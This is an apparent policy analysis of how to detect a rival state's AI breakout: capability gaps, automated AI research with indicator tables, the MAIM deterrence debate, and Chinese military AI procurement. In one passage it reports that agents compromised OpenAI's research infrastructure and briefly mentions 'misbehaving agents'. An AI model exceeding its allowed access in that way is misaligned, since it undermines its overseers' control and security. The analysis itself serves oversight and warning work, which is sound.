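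Most other estimates are lower. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. A UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) study reported by NDTV put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Sources disagree about the trend. CAISI's spring results showed the gap widening, but The Decoder pointed to an independent index that showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Most of these estimates lie between about two and eight months, and the most recent is near the lower end.

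An overall gap can also hide large differences between skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker at hacking. Across 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. An analyst worried about a military breakout should give the hacking results far more weight than the coding result.

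### DeepSeek, where the signs were public

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The company claimed that R1 outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

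The article lists signs that anyone could have found. Chinese media had been publishing glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, with details of its pursuit of AGI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about the company's capabilities several times. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, ran China's largest "computing voucher" programme, which reimbursed AI developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing a year. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

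These signs would have looked weaker at the time. Many Chinese start-ups had new offices and friendly press coverage, and the vouchers were open to other developers. The SemiAnalysis reports were much stronger evidence because they dealt with what DeepSeek itself could do. Much of what US intelligence knew is still secret, so analysts may have understood DeepSeek but failed to persuade anyone. Either way, there was no warning by Grabo's standard, because policymakers did not know they had been warned.

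Kimi K3 caused a similar shock in July 2026. Axios reported that American policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Those estimates were reasonable as averages, since Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, but the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. A government that plans around the average will be surprised whenever the gap is shorter, so a report to officials should give the range.

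### Mythos Preview, where the signs were private

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Outsiders learned of the leap because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

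General tests would have given analysts little help. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Mythos Preview and other models. On graduate-level science questions, Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4, which is within the margin of error. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. An analyst who had seen only the science results would have thought the two models nearly equal.

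If a rival's laboratory had trained this model without announcing it, its data centres and hiring would have looked much the same. If other developers had stayed on trend, the rival could have had about seven months to use the model before they caught up. Analysts could in principle have noticed DeepSeek's rise by reading more widely, but little would have been written about this model.

### Why public models set only a lower bound

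A rival can do at least as much as its published models show, because its laboratories may have better models in reserve. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, were still testing unreleased models when they found December's cryptographic weaknesses.

Withheld models can make the real gap larger or smaller than the public one, or even reverse it. If the rival's public models trail American ones by G months, American laboratories hold models back for A months and the rival's laboratories for R months, the rival's real lag is G + A − R. For example, if the public gap is two months, A is four and R is one, the rival is five months behind. If A and R are swapped, the rival is a month ahead. American officials can ask their own companies about A, but they have to estimate R from intelligence.

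A developer can also release a model with some of its abilities reduced. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot could presumably have released a model more capable of them, and outsiders could not tell from a low score on a hacking test how much more capable. The company may have been acting responsibly, as Anthropic appears to have been when it restricted Mythos Preview, but outsiders would see much the same thing if a laboratory were reserving the full version for its government.

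### Early evidence with many explanations

The first stage can give early notice of new physical weapons, but much less notice of cyber operations. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

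But commercial competition produces nearly all the same signs. CAISI notes that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July. A company growing this fast would buy chips, recruit researchers and advertise its test scores even if it had no military customers.

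A commercial motive does not rule out military use, since a government can take over a civilian model whenever it likes. That is a good reason to keep watching, but it applies to every strong model in the country at all times, so it cannot help an analyst tell when a breakout has begun. If the United States had issued a warning for each of R1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, officials would have received five in 21 months, with no known breakout after any of them. Sarma and colleagues also advise against treating capability milestones as "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response, because a milestone's importance is hard to specify in advance and people dispute that importance when the milestone arrives.

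The better indicators at this stage are departures from normal commercial behaviour, such as a busy data centre with no apparent customers. Even these have innocent explanations, so they are stronger grounds for closer intelligence collection than for a warning. The entries below are proposals, and their lead times are rough judgements, given separately for cyber capabilities and physical weapons.

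| Observable | Likely source | Innocent explanation | Probable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site has enough chips to train a frontier model, but no known customers or announced model | Satellite images, power contracts, chip orders | An unannounced product or weak sales | Cyber: months. Physical: years |
| State funding for one laboratory rises far above its usual level | Budgets, company filings | Industrial policy or a financial rescue | Cyber: months to years. Physical: years |
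| A rival's model matches the best available on unpublished hacking tests | Government testing institutes | Ordinary commercial progress | Cyber: none to months. Physical: little bearing |
| A leading laboratory goes twice its usual interval without a release while its data centres stay busy | Release records, power use | A failed training run, safety concerns or fear of distillation | Cyber: none to months. Physical: years |
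| Several senior researchers stop publishing or leave for a state institute at about the same time | Scientific papers, conference programmes, professional contacts | A new start-up, better pay or stricter company secrecy | Cyber: months. Physical: years |

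## Automated AI research as the second stage

Any estimate of how many months behind a rival is assumes that both sides keep roughly their usual pace. Automated AI research could break that assumption, because a laboratory whose models do much of the work of building their successors might improve far faster than its chips and staff would suggest. Sarma and colleagues consider this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 forum in the US Capitol put automated research among the capabilities that matter more than benchmark scores. It is difficult to observe from outside because nearly all the good evidence is inside the laboratories.

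### Degrees of automation

AI research consists of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use this breakdown and note that automation can range from suggesting hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers doing everything. An analyst could divide that range into four levels:

1. Assistance: people do the research, and AI writes some of the code or answers questions.
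2. Delegation: a person sets a well-defined task, and an AI agent (a system that can carry out a long series of actions by itself) completes it.
3. Project leadership: AI systems choose and run the experiments for a whole project, while people set the goal and judge the result.
4. Full autonomy: AI systems decide what to study and build the next model without people.

In September 2026 the leading American laboratories were mostly at the second level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

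The second stage of a breakout begins when AI systems do a large share of the research, but "a large share" is too vague to measure. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose a more exact test in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering if the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. A laboratory meets this test if, for example, losing the agents would cut output by 40 percent and losing half the staff would cut it by 30 percent. It helps that researchers from both Chinese and Western institutions endorsed the test. Outsiders can't run the experiment, but an employee could make a reasonable guess at the result.

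### The feedback loop and its limits

The loop starts when a laboratory uses its best model to work on code, experiments and new training methods. The laboratory builds the improvements from successful experiments into its next model. That model is better at research, so the laboratory uses many copies of it to help develop the following one. As Chan and colleagues point out, the copies can work in parallel and around the clock, provided there are enough chips to run them.

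Suppose the first new model takes 12 months, and each new model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, so the laboratory produces four generations in about 29 months, instead of the 48 it would need without the speedup. If research kept accelerating at this rate, any number of further generations would arrive before the end of the third year.

Training large models would probably slow this process, because it takes time however quickly AI writes the code. If three of the first 12 months go on a training run that nobody can shorten, the four generations take 12, 9, 7 and 5.7 months, and no later generation can take less than three. The example also depends on every generation bringing the same improvement. If good ideas become harder to find, the factor of 1.5 shrinks towards 1 and the acceleration fades.

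Computing power is another limit, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas gains little from having a thousand promising ones. OpenAI expects that computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. A rival with few chips would reach this limit sooner, which is a reason to keep tracking how many it has.

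The third limit is research judgement, the ability to decide which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. OpenAI reports that people still set its priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of its agents' output. As AI speeds up other work, the parts it does badly take up a larger share of researchers' time. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it eight times faster, the same project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56 percent, of the original time. This is a speed-up of less than 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Researchers could gain more by changing how they work, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one.

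These limits had not visibly stopped the acceleration by late 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### How far the leading laboratories have got

Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000.

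Such figures measure activity, and an agent can work for hours without achieving anything. OpenAI's data on success show that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported newer results from November. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

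Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The best evidence on how much faster the models themselves are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

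The size of the acceleration is highly uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so it shares their weaknesses. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

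A doubling in the pace of research does not prove that the feedback loop has taken hold, because laboratories could also double their pace through a one-time gain from adopting good coding agents. The two cases would look different only later, when the pace either kept rising with each new model or levelled off. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

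Even a one-off doubling of research pace would matter for warning, because a laboratory that kept a model private for three months would be hiding what used to be six months of progress. No comparable measurement of a Chinese laboratory appears to be public.

### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose two developments that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away. The first is a demonstration that AI systems can complete multiweek software engineering projects autonomously, and the second is the substantial automation of more than 50 percent of AI research by AI systems. Both are meant to prompt a review of plans, which requires less certainty than taking action would.

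The first trigger was close in late 2026, and whether AI had reached it depends on how one reads "show they can". OpenAI's intern handled some tasks worth a few days of skilled work, but the company's agents still needed help with many tasks of a few hours, so autonomous work lasting several weeks was not yet routine. A planner who waited for reliability, though, would be applying a stricter test than RAND's. One impressive success might satisfy the wording, and large teams of agents had by then solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

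Whether the second trigger has been met depends on the measure. By hours worked, OpenAI had passed the threshold by August, when its agents were doing 3.1 of every 4.1 days of work, or about 76 percent. By the share of work that AI leads, Anthropic was at 26 percent, about halfway to the threshold. OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, which is just short of the threshold, but this figure leaves out longer projects and decisions about what to study. The word "substantially" probably fits the share of work led by AI better than it fits hours, and on that reading neither company would have clearly crossed the threshold.

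The triggers call only for a reassessment, so being this close to both is reason enough to make one. An analyst studying a foreign rival would first have to obtain the figures.

### What an outsider could see

Sarma and colleagues warn that outsiders who infer automation from indirect signals will be far less reliable than laboratories that monitor themselves. Anthropic's public and private statements suggest how large the difference can be, even when a company publishes a good deal. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration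 by a factor of 1.97.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-caused doubling of the pace as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public report alone gave little reason to think so.

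If a rival's laboratory published nothing, analysts would have to look for side effects, such as a shift of computing power from customers to internal research. Chan and colleagues think that third parties can use public sources to estimate how a company distributes its computing power and how many researchers it has. Such estimates would have to be fairly crude. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, Astra's allotment of chips for one kind of training fell by a further 59.2 percent, while other models received 17.2 percent more. The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. A satellite measuring the building's heat would probably not have detected the shift. Even a visible shift could have an innocent explanation, such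 as safety testing or a large training run for an ordinary product.

Fewer publications could mean that researchers have found methods too valuable to share, but commercial secrecy would also explain the drop. Even in a report whose whole purpose was openness, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

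Hiring is harder to interpret because automation could raise or lower it. A laboratory might need fewer junior researchers, or it might hire more engineers to supervise agents and keep the chips running. A more useful sign would be spending on computing power that rises much faster than payroll, which a listed company's accounts might show. However, this could also happen because a company is short of money and has stopped hiring, or because it has just received a large delivery of chips. The clearest changes in working life are not visible from outside. At OpenAI, for instance, attendance fell at the office hours where researchers used to get technical help, and one team stopped holding them.

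Tighter security could mean that a laboratory has a method worth stealing or that it is afraid of its own software. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. A foreign analyst who noticed only the restrictions could have mistaken them for the start of a secret project.

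Faster releases are the easiest sign to see and perhaps the most misleading. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which can produce better models without any automated research. Competition can also lead a company to release small improvements more often. An analyst should therefore measure the gain in ability per month rather than the number of launches, then check whether growth in computing power explains that gain. METR could do this at Anthropic because it had the internal data.

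### An effort that lasted 88 hours

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* That is about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in about 440 years. An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work, and many of the agents may have duplicated each other's work or followed dead ends. But no mathematics department could assign 10,000 people to a problem and have them finish within four days.

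If a rival made a comparable effort to improve its models, the decisive part could be over before the first report reached an analyst, and weekly photographs might miss it completely.

The example is less alarming than it first appears. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a new way of training AI has to be tried on a model, which may take weeks. The 88 hours also exclude the years spent building the model and the data centre. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, people had done much of the thinking before the agents' 88 hours began.

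An indicator list should track a rival's ability to automate AI research, because the research effort itself may be too short to catch. This ability requires a strong model, enough chips to run thousands of copies of it, and software to coordinate them, all of which take much longer to acquire.

### Automated research as a red line

Some strategists want governments to treat a rival's automated research as a red line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no major power would stand by while another used AI to seek complete dominance. They expect states to deter such attempts by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct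 from the AI-assisted kind. This corresponds to the fourth level of automation above. Whether sabotage is wise is a separate question, and sabotage would require much stronger evidence than a warning does. But MAIM also depends on detection, because a red line is useless unless somebody can tell when a rival has crossed it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will often misjudge a rival's AI progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 is its main example. Progress might also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it might be spread over many laboratories and sites. In one hypothetical case, the United States sees China stockpile chips and concludes that it is racing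 ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, American agencies fail to notice a powerful new model design. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that *Superintelligence Strategy* never defines the line precisely. It quotes a later example from Hendrycks, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and argues that such a fleet would appear so late that there might be little time left to respond. It adds that a rival could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify a drastic response, because the help that AI gives researchers increases smoothly. MIRI also considers the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals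 to accept inspections but is hard to make credible until inspections reveal who has crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to detect and disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Governments could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it by talking to each other, although Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

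The reply is stronger on deterrence than on detection. Ambiguity may make a rival more cautious, but it doesn't help two analysts decide whether they are looking at the same thing. The definition does settle the present case. OpenAI's laboratory does not meet it because people still choose what to study, even though agents work three times as many hours as staff. But what happened there fits MIRI's worry about small steps. The ratio of agent work to human work rose from below 1 to 3.1 in roughly a summer, and it would be hard to identify a specific day when the situation changed.

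The estimate of months is not very reassuring either. METR needed 11 weeks inside a cooperative company to conclude that progress was about twice as fast, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If a recursion took three months, an investigation of that length would take most of that time, and a foreign intelligence service would have to investigate without the interviews.

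MIRI prefers earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. An analyst who followed that preference would return to the signs of the first stage, which are visible but weak. Automated research is much closer to what a government fears, but much harder to see. It belongs on the list mainly because a rival that has it may move through the remaining stages faster than its past record suggests, which is a reason to shorten every other estimate of lead time.

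### Proposed indicators

Two or three of these entries together, from independent sources, would be a good reason to collect more intelligence on the laboratory. The lead times are again rough, and those for physical weapons assume that manufacturing and training still take most of the time.

| Observable | Likely source | Innocent explanation | Probable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's models improve at twice their earlier monthly rate for a year, and growth in computing power does not explain it | Unpublished tests by government institutes, estimates of training compute | Distillation, tuning for tests, or a backlog of delayed models | Cyber: none to months. Physical: one year to several |
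| Computing power moves from customers to internal use and stays there for months | Company accounts, service limits, former employees | Safety testing, a large training run or weak demand | Cyber: months. Physical: years |
| Spending on computing power rises several times faster than the research payroll | Company accounts, job advertisements | A large chip delivery, cost cutting or outsourcing | Cyber: months. Physical: years |
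| A laboratory that regularly published its training methods stops, though the same researchers still work there | Scientific papers, conference programmes | Commercial secrecy or new export rules | Cyber: months. Physical: years |
| A laboratory abruptly isolates its research networks and limits which staff can use its best model | Job advertisements, suppliers, employees | An earlier theft, misbehaving agents or new regulations | Cyber: none to months. Physical: years |
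| Several employees independently say that losing their AI agents would hurt more than losing half their colleagues | Professional contacts, human intelligence | Boasting, or enthusiasm for a new tool | Cyber: none to months. Physical: one year to several |

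## Conversion of AI into weapons design

In the third stage, conversion, a rival turns general AI capability into a tested weapon design that a factory could build. This is the first stage in which the work itself is military, so commercial competition explains less of what analysts see, but much more of the work is secret. The public evidence, nearly all of it about China, consists mainly of purchase requests and research papers. It shows that the Chinese armed forces are trying out commercial AI models for many purposes, but not that those models have produced a new weapon.

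### From a model to a tested design

Engineers first need a capable model on a network where they can do secret work. Chinese institutes can easily download one of the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. To use a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation or a stolen copy.

They also need data on how earlier weapons performed and why parts failed. A general model has learned from published engineering, but these records are usually secret. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had a similar problem with military software. They thought outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the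 summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

With a model and data, engineers can simulate many designs, build prototypes of the best ones and test them. The tests show where the simulation was wrong, so the engineers correct it and start another round. After several rounds they freeze the design. For a cyber weapon, the prototype is a program and the test range is a copy of the target's network, so a round might take hours.

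### Which steps AI can shorten

AI has already made some simulations much faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos paper, cites a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, better hardware alone would have taken about 23 years to achieve that. The paper treats weather as representative of the complex physics simulations behind many modern weapons. But weather models can learn from decades of observations, while a model of a radically new missile may have data from only a handful of test flights, so simulations are likely to be least reliable for the most original designs.

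Materials research has a similar gap between computation and production. Generous and colleagues credit AI with finding nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. People still have to make the promising ones in quantity, shape them into parts and test whether they survive heat and vibration.

The savings are greatest when a computer can check an answer with little computation, as with some code-breaking problems. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who produce one promising idea a year at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. The agents would be better value even if each idea were a million times less likely to work. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and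 OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this argument look less speculative than it did a year earlier.

Physical weapons have no equivalent shortcut. Suppose a missile needs six rounds of development, each with four months of design, three of building and five of testing, for a total of 72 months. If AI cuts the design work to two weeks, each round still takes 8.5 months and the project takes 51 months. If better simulation also cuts the number of rounds to three, the project takes about 26 months.

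The larger saving in this example comes from skipping whole rounds, which is safe only if the engineers have good reason to trust the simulation. They learn whether to trust it by comparing its predictions with real tests, so a rival with long testing records would benefit more than a newcomer. Experienced engineers also notice when a result looks wrong or a proposed part can't be manufactured.

Generous and colleagues report that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Some of that time probably reflects caution and budgets, and a rival in a hurry might accept more risk. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this did little to reassure them because any state that made one would try to hide it. They want the US national laboratories to attempt such breakthroughs at scale, since no theory predicts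 what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find.

### What procurement notices can prove

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to attract companies that have never worked with it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, or about 375 a month. PLA units wanted tools to detect ships and submarines, support targeting, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months away, which suggests that the units were seeking experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

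This is only slightly reassuring, because the PLA has no reason to advertise its most secret projects. Probasco and colleagues also left most notices about AI for engineering to a later study, and those notices may matter most for weapons design.

A request does not show that anyone delivered a working product, and the researchers say they cannot tell which systems the PLA adopted. Contract awards are somewhat better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards in the same two years, made to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. A second contract is some evidence that the first went well, so an analyst with limited time should start with those 338. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading winners, and an analyst who watched only the famous AI companies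 would miss them.

Analysts could also lose access to procurement notices. Those that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. If new notices stopped appearing, an analyst would have to decide whether the PLA had started a secret programme or had stopped publishing them because foreigners were reading them.

### What is known of Chinese military use

On 20 November 2026, two US House committees published a joint report that used some military procurement records. The investigation focused on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) drew on company documents, expert consultations and classified briefings, and part of it remains classified. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter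 restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to choose striking examples.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the notices individually. In October 2024 the military sought GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai), for an office network. On 2 July it asked for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help with writing medical records, checking their quality and making clinical decisions. These requests show that the armed forces are adopting AI, but a civilian hospital or ministry might buy the same things.

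Two other notices come closer to conversion. One, from January 2026, requested servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could use Qwen and DeepSeek. In the other, from May, the military proposed running DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax on an internal network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents. That would let military engineers use capable models with secret data. But the notices do not show what the engineers would build, and it could be administrative software, such as a payroll system, rather than tools for weapons design.

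A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment for practising on computer systems. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is good evidence that the buyer wants AI for offensive training. The buyer could also use the range to test new weapons. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

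In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a military unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. An analyst should record the two notices separately but check whether they share a supplier or standard text before calling them a trend.

McFaul and Bresnick also found a request closer to weapons design than anything IANS describes. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The research probably concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. It could help design a missile that recognises its target or an aircraft that is harder to detect, but it could also be ordinary sensor research.

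At the per-chip speed assumed earlier for a site with 10,000 chips, sixteen chips would need about 20 years to match the training of DeepSeek's R1. They could run a downloaded model much sooner, so counting chips is a poor way to detect conversion.

The committees reported that individuals associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been arranging access to an unreleased model, buying an ordinary product or inspecting the company's security. For warning of a cyber breakout, this contact deserves more attention than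 all the office notices combined, because a model could pass through such a channel from the laboratory to operators without any public purchase.

Research papers can show work that has already been done. In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including research compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The foundation's own study, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), argues that the main capability to gain from American models is their step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive to build.

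Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that monitors social media. A 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could support navigation and targeting even if communications failed. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated maritime operations.

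The drone and maritime projects are better evidence of conversion than any purchase request, because the researchers had adapted a model to a military task. Neither shows a sudden change in the military balance. Unit 96941's paper appeared in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was already far behind the frontier. Because Reuters and Jamestown searched for distillation, their sample cannot show how common it is across Chinese military research.

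Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period in 2025, but reported that some powerful Chinese institutions backed the model while others remained sceptical. Anyone can download these models, so any lasting advantage would have to come from what the PLA adds to them, such as secret test data and good engineers, or from a version that the public cannot get.

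### More telling signs

An unusual rise in the number of prototypes would be more telling, if analysts first established what was usual. Suppose a rival normally tests two new designs a year in one class of weapon, each appearing independently. By chance alone, five or more would appear in about 5 percent of years. An analyst who watched ten such classes would see a jump of that size in at least one of them in about 42 percent of years. Requiring ten or more designs over two years, when four would be normal, cuts the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the ten classes to about 8 percent. Real prototypes tend to arrive in clusters, as budgets and military plans change, so false alarms would be more common than these figures suggest. The longer wait also uses up a year of lead time.

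Analysts should count designs separately from the prototypes built for each. If AI speeds up design, more designs may reach the test range, but if it makes simulation more reliable, each design may need fewer prototypes and tests. The total number of test flights could therefore stay level or even fall during a breakout.

A shorter interval between designs is harder to explain away. If a rival has produced a new missile of one type about every eight years and the next two arrive after three years each, the way it designs them has changed. The weakness of this indicator is that analysts need at least two designs to be sure. Small drones have shorter development cycles than missiles or aircraft, so a change in pace might appear there first.

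Specialists' disappearance from open publication has pointed to a secret weapons program before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that other countries must be working on a bomb. He was right about the United States. The gap in publication was informative because it covered a whole field and the missing authors had no obvious reason to stop. A few AI researchers who stop publishing may have joined a start-up, but that is a less likely explanation for a group of experts on heat-resistant materials or missile guidance, especially if they still work at the same institute.

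A laboratory that moves from three-month trials to large repeat orders for simulation computers and test instruments has probably found something worth pursuing.

### An aircraft laboratory with two customers

Suppose a laboratory designs wings for airliners and also works for the air force. It installs a new AI model, buys more computers, doubles the wind tunnel time it books and publishes fewer papers. The laboratory could be designing a secret combat aircraft, or a more efficient airliner whose manufacturer wants to keep its methods from competitors.

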